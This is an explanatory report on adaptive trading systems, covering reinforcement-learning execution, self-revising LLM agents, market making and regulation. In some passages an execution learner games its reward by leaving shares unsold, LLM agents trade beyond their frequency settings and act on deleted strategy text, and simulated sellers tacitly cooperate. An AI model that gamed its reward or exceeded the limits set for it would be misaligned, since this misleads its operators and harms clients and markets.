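# Financial systems that learn and change their own strategies

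## What separates an adaptive financial system from an automated one?

Financial firms use software to trade shares, decide who may borrow, screen payments for fraud and choose how to route money. Most of this software is rule-based, meaning that people wrote its response to each situation and the response changes only when people rewrite it. An adaptive system changes its own decision rule in response to data or results. Its designers choose a goal and a learning method, and the system learns a *policy*, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. That policy may be different next week. Both kinds of system are automated, and either can place thousands of orders without human input.

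To see the difference, suppose a pension fund wants to sell 390,000 shares of one company in a day. It places orders, which are instructions to buy or sell a stated quantity, often with a limit on the price. The bid is the highest price anyone currently offers to pay, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell. Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that stand ready both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices.

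If buyers will take 2,000 shares at $50.00, another 3,000 at $49.99, and so on down, an order to sell 390,000 shares at once would use up the best prices and sell the rest for much less. That fall in price is the order's price impact. A share has high liquidity when people can trade it in quantity with little price impact. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* that a single huge order also reveals the seller's intent and leaves no room to adjust later. Brokers therefore split the "parent" order into many small "child" orders, and a person or a program has to decide how much to sell each minute.

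### One sale, five designs

The simplest policy is a written rule to sell equal amounts at equal intervals, which traders call TWAP, for time-weighted average price. A US trading day has 390 minutes, so a fund selling 390,000 shares in a day sells 1,000 a minute whatever the price does. The Almgren–Chriss method of 2001 is a more complex written rule. It computes a schedule that weighs the price impact of selling fast against the risk that the price moves while the fund waits, but people still supply the formula and its assumptions about the market.

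A firm can instead fit a model to past data and then freeze it. The model might predict the price a few minutes ahead from recent prices and volumes, and the system sells more when the model predicts a fall. Nobody wrote this policy line by line, and it may be hard to interpret. But the policy doesn't change, so the same inputs produce the same order in March and in October.

Retraining on a schedule changes the policy in steps. For example, each month the firm refits the model to the latest year of data, and staff compare the new version with the old one and release the new one if it does better. The policy doesn't change between releases, so there is always a specific version to test and a date when it began trading.

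An adaptive system updates its model while it trades, without pausing. After each child order, it compares the price it got with the price it expected and adjusts its estimates, so its trading policy changes during the day. It may also explore by selling 1,400 shares in a minute when 1,000 looks best, to learn how far the price moves. This can lose money when the guess is bad. The system's orders also move the prices it learns from, so it partly creates its own data. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, the economist Itay Goldstein describes algorithms of this type as trying different actions in different market conditions and keeping track of what works. He argues that the resulting strategies are hard to predict and that the people who deployed the algorithms would not have thought of them.

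The last design hands over the goal and leaves the strategy open. An LLM agent, a large language model connected to tools, receives an instruction such as "sell these shares by the close at the best price available" and works out how. Shen and colleagues built a restrained version, PACE. An LLM reads the recent market history, divides the selling period into *N* slots, and gives each slot a preference score *a* between −1 and 1, along with one overall confidence score *c* between 0 and 1. A formula then sets the share of the order that goes to slot *n*:

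$$w_n = (1-\lambda c)\,\frac{1}{N} + \lambda c\,\frac{e^{a_n}}{\sum_{j} e^{a_j}}$$

The left-hand term is the even TWAP split, and the right-hand term is the model's preference. The designers set λ, which limits how much the preference counts, to 0.3. With six slots, full confidence and the most lopsided scores possible, the favoured slot's share rises from about 17% to about 30%. The pension fund would then sell roughly 115,000 shares in that slot instead of 65,000. A second LLM step then adjusts each minute's order to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the even amount.

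On Shenzhen Stock Exchange data from April 2026, the better of two PACE versions beat TWAP by 1.02 basis points (hundredths of a percent) and the strongest trained model by 0.65. The margin over TWAP is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 2.12. The test was a backtest, which replays the strategy against recorded prices. Its matching procedure checks an order's price but ignores its size, and the recorded prices do not react to the orders, so the test leaves out price impact, the main reason for splitting a sale. The average order was worth only about $21,000.

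PACE makes a new plan for every sale but carries nothing from one sale to the next. The language model, its instructions and the formulas stay as the designers left them, so PACE is not adaptive by the definition above. Other projects let the strategy change. *EvolveTrade* (2026) treats the written instructions of an LLM trading agent as its policy and periodically revises them based on the agent's tool use and the portfolio's returns. In *MadEvolve* (2026), an LLM edits trading code directly, including one function that decides what to trade and another that decides how to price the orders. In each round the LLM rewrites one of the two functions, a backtester scores the result, and the program keeps the best version of each function. The winning strategy had a new formula for position sizes and a new schedule for exiting losing positions. In *AlgoEvolve* (Sharma and Shroff, 2026), an LLM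 writes trading programs, and an outer loop also rewrites the instructions that guide the LLM.

These three projects mostly concern what to buy and hold, which is a broader task than selling one block. None of this shows how such agents perform in live markets. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that most of the evidence on LLM agents that execute orders comes from backtests, historical replay or dry runs.

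### Learning is one question, permission another

A financial system's autonomy is separate from its ability to learn, though people often confuse the two. Autonomy is how far a system may act without a person's approval. A system can have a lot of autonomy without ever learning, or need approval for every action even though it learns constantly. Goldstein says earlier technology lacked the ability to act autonomously, but ordinary trading algorithms have long placed orders without anyone approving each one, as his own account of high-frequency trading acknowledges. He then describes a different ability as new, which is that the algorithms find their own strategies.

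| | A person approves before anything happens | The system acts without approval |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy stays fixed** | A written fraud rule flags a payment, and an analyst decides whether to block it | A TWAP program sells 1,000 shares a minute until the order is complete |
| **The policy changes with results** | A search like *MadEvolve* proposes new trading code, and a trader reads it before any of it runs live | An execution model revises its estimates after every child order and goes on selling |

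The bottom-left cell covers two arrangements. A firm can require approval for each action, or it can require approval for each change of policy and let the system act on its own between changes. Monthly retraining with a sign-off is the second arrangement. Once someone approves the policy, the system can place thousands of orders without individual approval. This stops working when the policy changes faster than anyone can review it.

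### What adaptation is for, and what it costs

Firms accept that difficulty because a fixed policy works less well as conditions change. Machine-learning researchers call it *distribution shift* when a change in the world makes new data differ from the data a system learned from. Shen and colleagues note that real markets may not follow the form a trading model assumes, and that the model's parameters drift over time. A lender has a similar problem if it fitted its credit model during years of low unemployment and then a recession begins. Fraud is worse because thieves change their behavior partly in response to the rule. Once they discover that a bank checks transfers above $1,000, they send $950. Traders can similarly exploit a competitor's regular selling pattern if they spot it.

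Faster adaptation is not always better. *EvolveTrade* varied how often its agent revised its own instructions and found that moderate intervals gave the most stable balance between adaptation and performance. One plausible reason is that a short run of returns is mostly noise, so an agent that rewrites its strategy after every bad week will often be reacting to bad luck.

An adaptive system is harder to vouch for than an automated one. A firm can read a written rule, debate it, test it and approve it once. A model that no longer learns is harder to read, but the firm can still test it and know that the same model will trade. An adaptive system can change after it is tested, and KVR Murty of the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) has asked how anyone approves a strategy that rewrites itself.

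The distinction matters under existing Indian rules because they regulate changes to an algorithm. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular on algorithms that brokers make available to the public, requires a broker to get the exchange's permission for each algorithm and approval for any later modification. Stricter terms apply to a "black box", an algorithm whose logic users cannot see or replicate. If that logic changes, the provider must register it as a new algorithm and maintain a new research report on it. After brokers and software vendors asked for more time, SEBI (2025) moved the start from August to October 2025 and then extended it again.

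Of the pension fund's five designs, the written rule and the frozen model need one approval each under that procedure. If the exchange counts retraining as a change of logic, a black-box model retrained monthly needs twelve registrations a year, and one that updates every minute would need 390 a day. If the exchange instead treats the learning procedure as the "logic", one registration is enough, because the procedure stays constant while the policy it produces varies. But the exchange will then have approved a way of arriving at strategies without seeing the strategies themselves. India's planned guidelines will have to settle which reading is right, because the circular leaves the exchanges to specify when an algorithm needs re-approval.

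### Fixed rules fail too: Knight Capital

Systems that follow fixed rules can also be dangerous. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through software that did not learn. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the cause in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router took in parent orders and sent child orders to trading venues. It still contained the code for an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 the firm installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, and this code reused the flag that had once switched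 Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked his work, and no written procedure required a check.

When the market opened, seven of the eight servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg. Its counter no longer worked, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and helped move the price by over 10%.

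People had chances to stop it. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails naming the Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the stray trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and Power Peg started on those too. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

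The router had as much autonomy as any learning system could need, but its policy never changed in response to anything. The failure occurred because the code on the servers was not what Knight's staff believed it was. Investigators could therefore trace it to a specific edit in 2005 and a server that was missed when new code was copied in 2012. The SEC noted that a second review of the installation could have caught the missed server, and that retesting in 2005 could have exposed the disabled counter. Removing the old code fixes the fault permanently.

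A learned failure need not involve any mistake of that sort. Every server can hold the right code, and the code can do exactly what its authors specified, which is to raise a measured number called the *reward*. The failure arises when unwanted behaviour also raises that number. An execution model rewarded for beating the day's average price might learn to hold back shares in a falling market and leave part of the order unsold. Its score would improve as it did so, whereas Knight's losses mounted within minutes. Reviewers who read the program would find no fault in the learning procedure. Rolling back to last week's version would restore last week's behaviour, but the same reward and similar data could lead the system to the same failure again.

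Some of the controls that Knight lacked would work against either kind of failure. An automatic cap on the firm's total exposure blocks further orders regardless of why they are being sent. Comparing the orders that leave a router with those that entered it would have exposed Knight's fault almost immediately, but it would miss a learned strategy that trades the wrong way in permitted amounts.

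## How does a system change its own strategy?

The simplest self-changing system keeps one number and corrects it after every result. Take the program that sells the pension fund's 390,000 shares. To decide how fast to sell, it needs an estimate of how far a 1,000-share order pushes the price down, and every order it places gives it a fresh measurement. It can update the estimate like this:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + a \times (\text{observation} - \text{old estimate})$$

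Here *a* is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.1, an order that costs 3.0 cents a share raises an estimate of 2.0 cents to 2.1 cents.

Each update multiplies the weight of all earlier data by 1 − *a*, so recent data count most. With *a* = 0.1, the old estimate keeps 90% of its weight after one observation, 81% after two and about 10% after 22. If trading thins out at lunchtime and the true cost jumps from 2 cents to 4, a program that sells once a minute will raise its estimate from 2 cents to about 3.8 after 22 minutes.

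A larger *a* closes the gap sooner but lets in more noise. Other people trade at the same moment, so single measurements scatter around the true cost. If they typically miss by 2 cents, the choice of *a* looks like this:

| Learning rate *a* | Orders needed to close 90% of the gap | Typical error from noise once the estimate settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 114 | 0.2 cents |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.5 cents |
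| 0.5 | 4 | 1.2 cents |

The best setting depends on how often the true cost changes and how noisy the measurements are, and the designer has to choose it before knowing either. The same trade-off appears when a system revises a page of instructions. In *EvolveTrade*, over three simulated months, the agent returned an average of 0.16% a month when it rewrote its instructions every day, 1.78% when it rewrote them every five days, and 1.54% when it rewrote them every seven days.

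### From an estimate to a strategy

Reinforcement learning connects estimates to choices. The system tries actions and comes to favour those that brought more reward. The *state* is what the system observes when it chooses, such as the minutes left, the shares still unsold and the gap between bid and ask. An *action* is something it can do, such as selling 500, 1,000 or 1,400 shares. The *reward* is the number it receives afterwards, for example the money raised above or below a benchmark. The *policy* maps each state to an action.

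Q-learning, the method Goldstein uses in his experiments, keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. Each entry, *Q*, estimates the total reward from taking that action in that state and choosing well from then on. After every action the system updates one entry:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + a\,[\,r + g \max Q' - Q\,]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *Q′* stands for the table's entries for the state the system has now reached, and max *Q′* is the highest of them. The discount factor *g*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts compared with reward now. This formula has the same form as the price-impact formula, but the observation is replaced by *r* + *g* max *Q′*, in which *r* is an actual result and *g* max *Q′* is another estimate.

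Suppose the entry for selling 1,400 shares in some state is 10, with *a* = 0.1, *r* = 4, *g* = 0.9 and max *Q′* = 8. The target is 4 + 0.9 × 8 = 11.2, which is 1.2 above the current entry, so the entry rises by a tenth of the difference, to 10.12. If the entry for selling 1,000 shares in the same state is 10.05, selling 1,400 now ranks above selling 1,000. The next time this state comes up, the program will sell 1,400 shares instead of 1,000, so its strategy has changed without anyone editing it.

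The max *Q′* term lets the program learn from delayed consequences. Suppose the same action earns the same reward of 4 but leaves the program with far too many shares near the close, where even the best action is worth −20. The target is then 4 − 18 = −14, and the entry falls from 10 to 7.6. Over repeated passes, the program also lowers the values of the decisions earlier in the day that led to the bad position.

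### Trying things that look worse

The program only learns about actions it takes. If its first few sales of 1,400 shares happened to come while the price was falling, the entry for that action will be too low, and a program that always picks the action with the highest entry may never try it again and correct the error. One common remedy is to choose at random a small part of the time. At 10%, a program that makes 390 decisions a day makes about 39 random ones, and any of them can lose money. Payment companies face a simpler version of the problem, known as a bandit, in which a choice does not affect the next situation the system faces.

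Designers generally reduce exploration as the estimates become more reliable, Goldstein notes. An early trial can correct a large error, but after thousands of trials, another one adds very little and costs just as much. This reasoning assumes that the problem doesn't change. If the market changes after exploration has almost stopped, the program keeps updating its estimates for the actions it takes but learns nothing new about the ones it avoids. A system that is supposed to keep adapting therefore has to keep exploring a little, despite the continuing cost.

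### When the table gets too big

Tables grow very fast. Suppose the selling program distinguishes 390 minutes, 391 levels of unsold stock, ten sizes of bid–ask gap and ten levels of volatility, and has five possible actions. Its table has about 76 million entries. At 390 decisions a day, trying each entry once would take more than 700 years.

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable values called weights. In deep Q-learning, the network takes the state as input and outputs an estimated value for every action. Training adjusts the weights so that the output moves toward the same target as before, *r* + *g* max *Q′*. Similar inputs tend to give similar outputs, so what the network learns with 10,000 shares left also changes its estimates for 11,000. This makes learning feasible with so many states, but a correction in one situation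 can also shift behaviour in others that the system has not met. Reviewers also have no single table entry to look up.

Other methods skip the table of values and train a network to choose the trade directly. Koulouris and Campajola (2026) used one of these methods in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* to train pairs of selling programs. In their simulated market, each program has 100 units to sell over ten periods, and selling lowers the price for both. The network's inputs are the current price, the program's remaining stock, the period number, and the program's own trades and the market prices so far in that sale. The reward for each period is the cash from that period's trade minus a tenth of the whole holding's value at the starting price.

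The programs complete 200 sales with their policies unchanged, update their weights from the results, discard the data and repeat the process. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, limits how far one update can move the policy by removing the benefit of changing any action's probability by more than about 10%. The learning rate falls steadily over 40,000 sales. The random variation in the network's output shrinks to about a sixteenth of its initial size over the first three-quarters of training and then stays constant.

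### Learning in a simulator, then trading with a frozen policy

After training, Koulouris and Campajola froze the weights and ran 500 test sales. Many systems described as adaptive work this way. They learn from simulated or historical markets, then operate with a fixed policy.

Such a system doesn't adapt, though it can appear to. The frozen network trades faster or slower as prices move, because prices are among its inputs, and it takes account of its earlier trades in the same sale. But each sale starts with a blank history, so earlier sales don't affect its trading.

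Training in a simulator is faster than training on live trades, and it puts no money at risk. A fund that made one sale every trading day would need about 159 years to complete 40,000 sales, and during the early years it would be trading badly with real money.

The weakness of this approach is its reliance on a simulator. Xia, You and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies, that learned policies can exploit quirks in a backtester or its cost assumptions and then fail badly on new data. Koulouris and Campajola set random price movements to almost zero to see the effect of the programs' trades clearly. That was sensible for their experiment, but a policy trained under those conditions has not been trained on sudden news.

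Learning on live results removes the mismatch, since the rewards come from the real market and include the system's own price impact. But it is slow, because a firm can't replay a trading day to see what a different order would have done. Some firms may combine the two methods by starting with a simulator-trained policy and letting live results adjust it gradually. Outsiders can't count how many do because, as Goldstein points out, no data are available on which market participants rely on which algorithms.

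### How LLM agents change without retraining

A trading firm that rents access to an LLM often cannot change the model's weights. But the output also depends on the input text, so changing that text can change the policy while the weights stay fixed. Xia and colleagues use the term *self-evolution* for updates that an agent manages itself and keeps from one decision to the next.

The most common component is a memory of notes. Once the result of a trade is known, the LLM writes a short note recording a lesson, such as "cut bank shares before central-bank meetings". Software turns each note into a list of numbers that represents its content. Before a later decision, the software finds the notes most similar to the current situation and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives.

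Reflection adds a step in which the system reviews a run of trades and revises what it has stored. *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) describes an agent that refines its notes on chart patterns according to how trades based on them turned out. In *TrustTrade* (2026), the reflection module tracks whether a strategy's recent returns are improving or worsening, and gives less weight to strategies in decline.

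An agent can also edit its standing instructions. In *EvolveTrade*, a second LLM call revises them based on the agent's returns and its stated reasons for each holding. In a January 2025 test, the revised instructions told the agent to put more weight on longer-run, risk-adjusted returns and to treat news only as confirmation. The agent then held 2.9% of its portfolio in the chipmaker Nvidia, while the same agent with fixed instructions held 10.7%. Nvidia fell 17% on the next trading day. This shows that editing the instructions can change an agent's allocation, but it is a single case that the developers selected.

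*MadEvolve* goes further by editing code. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes a programming agent that edits its own codebase. Code is easier to check in programming than in trading because a program passes or fails its tests within seconds.

*SHARP* (2026) points out that many prompt-editing methods treat the prompt as a single block of text, while a trading agent's profits arrive late and depend heavily on luck. After a bad week, it is hard to tell which of forty instructions, if any, was at fault. Q-learning at least assigns each result to a particular state and action.

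### Does the rewriting improve decisions?

The evidence is mixed, and it is stronger for reducing losses than for raising profits. Most of the favourable results come from researchers testing their own designs in simulation.

*AEL* (2026) reports the clearest gain. Its agent's Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by how much returns vary, was 1.35 with no memory, 1.68 with memory, and 2.13 with memory and reflection, averaged over five runs. *AEL* attributes the second increase to reflection filtering out misleading notes. *TradingGroup* (2025) improved both return and risk on four stocks, but it added reflection together with a better method of retrieving notes, so the result does not isolate the effect of reflection. In *TrustTrade*, memory and reflection reduced risk substantially and slightly lowered returns.

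*EvolveTrade* had the best return and Sharpe ratio of the LLM agents in three of six one-month tests. In another month it came second to a different agent that revised its own strategy. Agents with fixed prompts beat it in the other two. One of those was April 2025, when the market fell sharply and then recovered, conditions in which adaptation ought to help. The self-revising agent began to calculate suitable measures, such as how much it might lose on a bad day, which the fixed agent with the same tools never did. It still lost 6.6%, compared with 4.7% for the fixed agent.

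Wu, Cai and Wang (2026), in *MemTrial*, offer an explanation of why notes about past trades help so little. Agents usually judge a note by the result of the decisions that used it. Suppose a note advises buying more technology shares, the market rises, and the portfolio gains 2.8%. The agent credits the note with the gain, but if the portfolio would have gained 2.9% without it, the note lowered the return.

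To measure what each note contributed, Wu and colleagues had an LLM draft the same portfolio decision repeatedly, with different combinations of four notes. All the drafts were for the same market on the same date, so the difference between drafts with and without a note estimates that note's effect. Across four test settings built on real prices, the usual credit had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the performance of a portfolio split equally across the assets. Its correlation with the note's measured contribution was between −0.03 and 0.11, so these agents were in effect learning which notes they had happened to read before the market went up.

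In their results, four existing methods of learning from experience beat the same model without memory in only 7 of 16 comparisons, sometimes by less than the variation between repeated runs. In 4 of the 16, the method had received no feedback since July 2019, so those comparisons are weak evidence about continuous learning. The methods beat the model without memory in 5 of the other 12.

<br>

*MemTrial* acts on its notes only when their scores have already predicted results on dates not used to calculate them. Otherwise it stays near a cautious reference portfolio. Wu and colleagues first tested it with planted notes, some useful and some misleading. When the useful ones had a strong effect, the notes passed the test on up to 85% of decisions and returns improved. With real notes, they passed on at most 0.6% of decisions in two of the three real-market benchmarks. In the third they passed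 on about 15%, and acting on them earned slightly less than ignoring them, though the difference could be chance. So the method can find good lessons when they exist, but few of the real notes carried over to later dates.

Those tests replayed recorded prices. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran five LLMs with and without memory for about 30 days in April and May 2026, using simulated money at live prices. With memory, the average size of the worst losses fell for all five models. Returns rose for two, by 1.9 and 2.9 percentage points, and fell for three, by between 1.3 and 6.5 points. The models used the same memory system very differently. GPT-5.4, for example, searched its memory 332 times in the month but had stored only one note. One month is too short to conclude much about returns, but it is more encouraging that the worst losses shrank for all five models.

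The longest record, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), comes from a company that operates such agents and covers two groups of them over roughly six months. In the newer group, which traded mostly simulated money, agents that wrote to memory more often tended to make less profit (correlation −0.20). That doesn't prove that memory hurt them, since losing agents may have more to write about. But memory clearly caused some errors. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that had been deleted from its settings, and was still citing that text three weeks later.

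### What designers still decide

Designers of a learning system still choose its reward, the data it sees, the actions it may take, its limits and how fast it learns. Koulouris and Campajola set the permitted range for each trade and forced the programs to sell whatever was left in the last period. The *EvolveTrade* agent could hold only cash and fifteen large US stocks, could not bet on a price falling, and had three tools. Its developers also wrote the second LLM call's instruction for revising the prompt.

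The designers of a learning system no longer decide what it does in a given situation. No one at the pension fund can look up how many shares a learning program will sell at 2:15 next Thursday with 80,000 left, because the answer depends on results that haven't happened yet. With an LLM agent, the designers may not know which calculations it will base the decision on. *AlgoEvolve* also rewrites its own search instructions, so its designers have handed over part of the learning method as well.

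The remaining fixed parts can still have a large influence. In the newer group that Barton and colleagues studied, users set risk on a five-point scale, and each step up added about 0.4 to the agent's leverage, the size of its position relative to the money behind it. The software also showed agents the three assets with the largest recent gains. Agents chose the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. The display's design had in effect created a preference for the top three, although no one had written a rule to prefer them.

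A setting also constrains an agent only if something enforces it. The company's older system kept agents close to their trading-frequency setting even when the user's written strategy called for more trading. In the newer system, agents often traded far more than the same kind of setting allowed because they were following the written strategy. When an LLM receives a limit only as text, the limit is just one more input to its decision. Separate software can enforce the limit by checking each order and blocking any that break it.

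## How do adaptive systems trade, and do they beat fixed rules?

An adaptive system is harder to test and approve than a fixed rule, so it is worth using only if it trades better. Fixed rules for selling a large block of shares are hard to beat. The simplest is TWAP, which splits the order evenly over time. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) describes it as a standard algorithm at banks and hedge funds. The Almgren–Chriss schedule improves on TWAP by taking risk into account.

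### The schedule a learner has to beat

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, balance price impact against the risk of waiting. Their schedule minimises *E* + λ*V*, where *E* is the expected cost of the sale, *V* is the variance of that cost, and λ measures how much the fund dislikes uncertainty.

They also divide price impact into two parts. Permanent impact lowers the price for the rest of the sale, and temporary impact lowers it only for the shares sold at that moment. If both grow in proportion to the speed of selling, the number of shares the fund should still hold at time *t* is

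$$x(t) = X\,\frac{\sinh(k(T-t))}{\sinh(kT)}, \qquad k \approx \sqrt{\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{\eta}}$$

Here *X* is the starting holding, *T* is the deadline, σ is the share's volatility and η is the strength of the temporary impact. The hyperbolic sine, sinh, makes the holding fall quickly at first and more slowly later. Doubling the volatility doubles *k*, so the fund sells more of its shares early. Quadrupling the temporary impact halves *k* and spreads the sale more evenly over time.

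Suppose *kT* is 2 for the pension fund with 390,000 shares to sell in 390 minutes. The program sells about 2,070 shares in the first minute and 550 in the last. By the middle of the day, it has 32% of the shares left, compared with 50% under TWAP. If the fund doesn't mind risk at all, λ is zero and the schedule becomes TWAP.

The program can compute this plan before the market opens and never change it. Almgren and Chriss prove that recalculating at noon gives the rest of the same plan. In their model, past price changes don't help predict future ones, so the morning's prices give the fund no reason to change the plan. A learner can only improve on the plan where the model is wrong, for instance because liquidity changes during the day or the order book (the list of outstanding offers) helps to predict costs.

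Almgren and Chriss looked at some of these cases. If price changes tend to continue or reverse, a strategy that exploits this gains a small amount that doesn't grow with the size of the sale, so the gain matters less for large sales. When a news announcement is scheduled, the best strategy follows one fixed plan until the result is known, then switches to another. For unexpected events, they recommend watching the market and reacting quickly.

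### Learning to sell a block of shares

Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution*, ran the first large test of a learner on this task. They trained the learner on 12 months of detailed order data for Amazon, Qualcomm and Nvidia and tested it on another 6 months. The learner had to sell 5,000 or 10,000 shares within two or eight minutes.

At each of four or eight decision points, the learner takes in the time and number of shares remaining. It then cancels its outstanding order and offers all the remaining shares at a new price, set relative to the current ask. Its reward is the cash it receives, measured against the midpoint between bid and ask at the start. When time runs out, the simulator sells whatever is left at the best prices buyers are offering, however low. Training works backwards from this forced sale, using the cost of the final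 step to find the best choice one step earlier, and repeating this back to the first decision point.

The fixed rule, "submit and leave", offers all the shares at one well-chosen price and sells any left over at the deadline. The learning system's trading costs were 27% to 36% lower than the rule's. It had learned to lower its price as time ran short, and by more when it had many shares left.

Part of that gain didn't come from learning. Submit and leave can't revise its order, so a simple fixed rule that lowered the price every 15 seconds would probably have closed some of the gap. Giving the learner three market measures produced a cleaner result, cutting its costs by a further 13% on average. The measures were the bid–ask spread, the cost of selling everything immediately, and whether recent trades had come mostly from buyers or sellers. A fourth measure, the imbalance between the volumes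 offered at the bid and the ask, predicted costs but reduced them by only 0.13%, because the best price to offer was the same whatever the imbalance. The test ignored exchange fees and delays, and the policy didn't change during the six test months.

Macrì and Lillo (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Execution when Liquidity is Time-Varying*, tested the case where a fixed schedule should do poorly. In their simulated market, price impact rises or falls during the sale, and the learner isn't given the direction. It sells 20 shares over ten steps, with a starting price of $10. At each step, it chooses how many shares to sell based on the time, its remaining shares and, in some versions, the price. Its reward is the cash from each sale after temporary impact.

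The learner used double deep Q-learning, which keeps two copies of the neural network. One copy picks the action, and an older copy estimates what that action is worth. A single network doing both jobs tends to overestimate an action's value, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. The learner trained on 10,000 sales with rising impact and 10,000 with falling impact, then ran 5,000 test sales of each kind with its weights frozen. For constant impact, it trained on 10,000 sales of that kind. The table gives the average cost in dollars of selling the $200 holding.

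| Price impact during the sale | TWAP | Learner without price | Learner with price | Calculated optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.261 | 0.270 | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Rising | 0.233 | 0.255 | 0.132 | 0.145 |
| Falling | 0.359 | 0.370 | 0.246 | 0.257 |

With constant impact, TWAP is optimal and the learner comes close to it. With changing impact, the learner given the price saves 10 or 11 cents, about 5 or 6 basis points of the sale. Without the price, it does worse than TWAP because it cannot distinguish between the types of market. The learner with the price also beats the calculated optimum in both cases. That should be impossible when impact follows a known path and prices barely move on their own, so the benchmark was probably not an exact optimum.

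The learner's own impact on the price was also unusually easy to measure. A typical two-share sale moved the simulated price about 200 times as far as random noise did, so a single trade was almost enough to determine the current impact. In a real market, other people's trades would hide most of that effect.

In Macrì and Lillo's last experiment, the impact varies randomly around an average. The learner beat an approximate formula, with a cost of $0.257 against $0.313 when impact drifted back to its average slowly, and $0.316 against $0.502 when it drifted back fast. They didn't report TWAP for this experiment, but its expected cost should be about $0.26 in both settings, because the cost of an even split is proportional to the impact, and the average impact was the same as in the constant case. The learner roughly matched that when impact drifted back slowly and did worse when it drifted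 back fast.

Results on recorded prices are positive but modest. Macrì and Lillo describe an earlier study in which double deep Q-learning beat TWAP on seven of nine stocks. If the stocks were independent, a method with no advantage would do at least that well about 9% of the time. *RL-Exec* (2025) reports that its strategy, trained on January 2020, beat TWAP at selling bitcoin in February 2020, the only month tested. The comparison applied the same fees and price impact to every strategy, and it averaged each day's ten sales so that sales in the same market conditions didn't count as separate evidence.

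*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimum Order Execution* (2026) reports larger gains, including 0.38% over TWAP on shares of Perion Network, a small company, during a rising market in 2021. On a day when Facebook's share price fell, its learner beat VWAP, a schedule that follows the day's usual trading volume, by 0.1%. It did this by selling less as the price dropped, so the gain came from better timing and provides little evidence about price impact. The same policy could do badly on a different falling day.

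The evidence suggests that a learned policy can reduce the cost of trading a large order when it uses relevant information that a fixed schedule ignores. The saving is usually a few basis points compared with a good schedule, and most of the evidence comes from simulation. Two learners selling the same asset at once may also save money by tacitly cooperating, as Koulouris and Campajola found in their simulation.

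### Market making

A market maker earns the spread but has to take whatever trades arrive. Suppose it bids $49.99 and asks $50.01. Each time it buys 100 shares and then sells them, it earns $2. If many people sell to it at once, it may end up with 5,000 shares, and a 10-cent fall in the price would then cost it $500, as much as it earns on 250 of those round trips. The danger is worst when the sellers know something the market maker doesn't, because they sell just before the price falls.

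A simple fixed rule moves both quotes according to the firm's inventory, the number of shares it holds. It might lower both by one cent for every 1,000 shares held. The lower ask attracts buyers and the lower bid discourages sellers, so the inventory shrinks.

A learner observes its inventory, the spread, recent trades and volatility, then chooses where to put its bid and ask. A typical reward is

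$$\text{reward} = \text{change in (cash + inventory} \times \text{mid-price)} - c\,q^2$$

where *q* is the inventory and *c* sets the penalty for holding it. Because the penalty grows with the square, a setting that charges $1 for holding 1,000 shares charges $25 for holding 5,000. Without a penalty, a learner that trains during a rising market can earn the most by buying shares and keeping them. It would then be betting on the price while appearing to make markets, and the reward would look excellent until the market fell.

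With a suitable penalty, the learner can discover the inventory rule by itself and add to it. It may widen its quotes when prices are volatile, or pull back its bid when sellers rush in. A fixed rule can include these responses too, so the fair comparison is with a carefully tuned rule rather than with quotes that never move.

The policy can still do all of this after its designers freeze it, since inventory and volatility are among its inputs. Continued learning would help if the relationship between these inputs and profit changed. It is more practical for a market maker than for the pension fund, since an active market maker may complete thousands of trades in a day.

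These systems are hard to judge from historical data. Exchanges generally fill orders at the same price on a first-come, first-served basis, so a backtest has to estimate whether the learner's order would have reached the front of the queue. If the estimate is too optimistic, the backtest includes profitable trades that would never have happened.

### Hedging

Hedging is trading to cancel a risk the firm already has. Suppose a bank has sold options that let customers buy 10,000 shares at a set price. If the share price rises, the bank owes more, so it holds some shares to offset the loss. The standard rule uses the option's *delta*, which is how much its value changes when the share price rises by $1. With a delta of 0.5, the bank holds 5,000 shares. If the price rises and delta becomes 0.6, it buys another 1,000.

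The textbook hedging rule assumes that trading is free and continuous. If trading costs 2 cents a share, buying 1,000 shares and selling them again when the price falls back costs $40. A learning system's reward can subtract both trading costs and hedging errors, usually with a heavier penalty for large losses. The system can then learn to ignore small mismatches between its holdings and delta, and to act sooner when the option is close to expiry, because delta can change quickly then.

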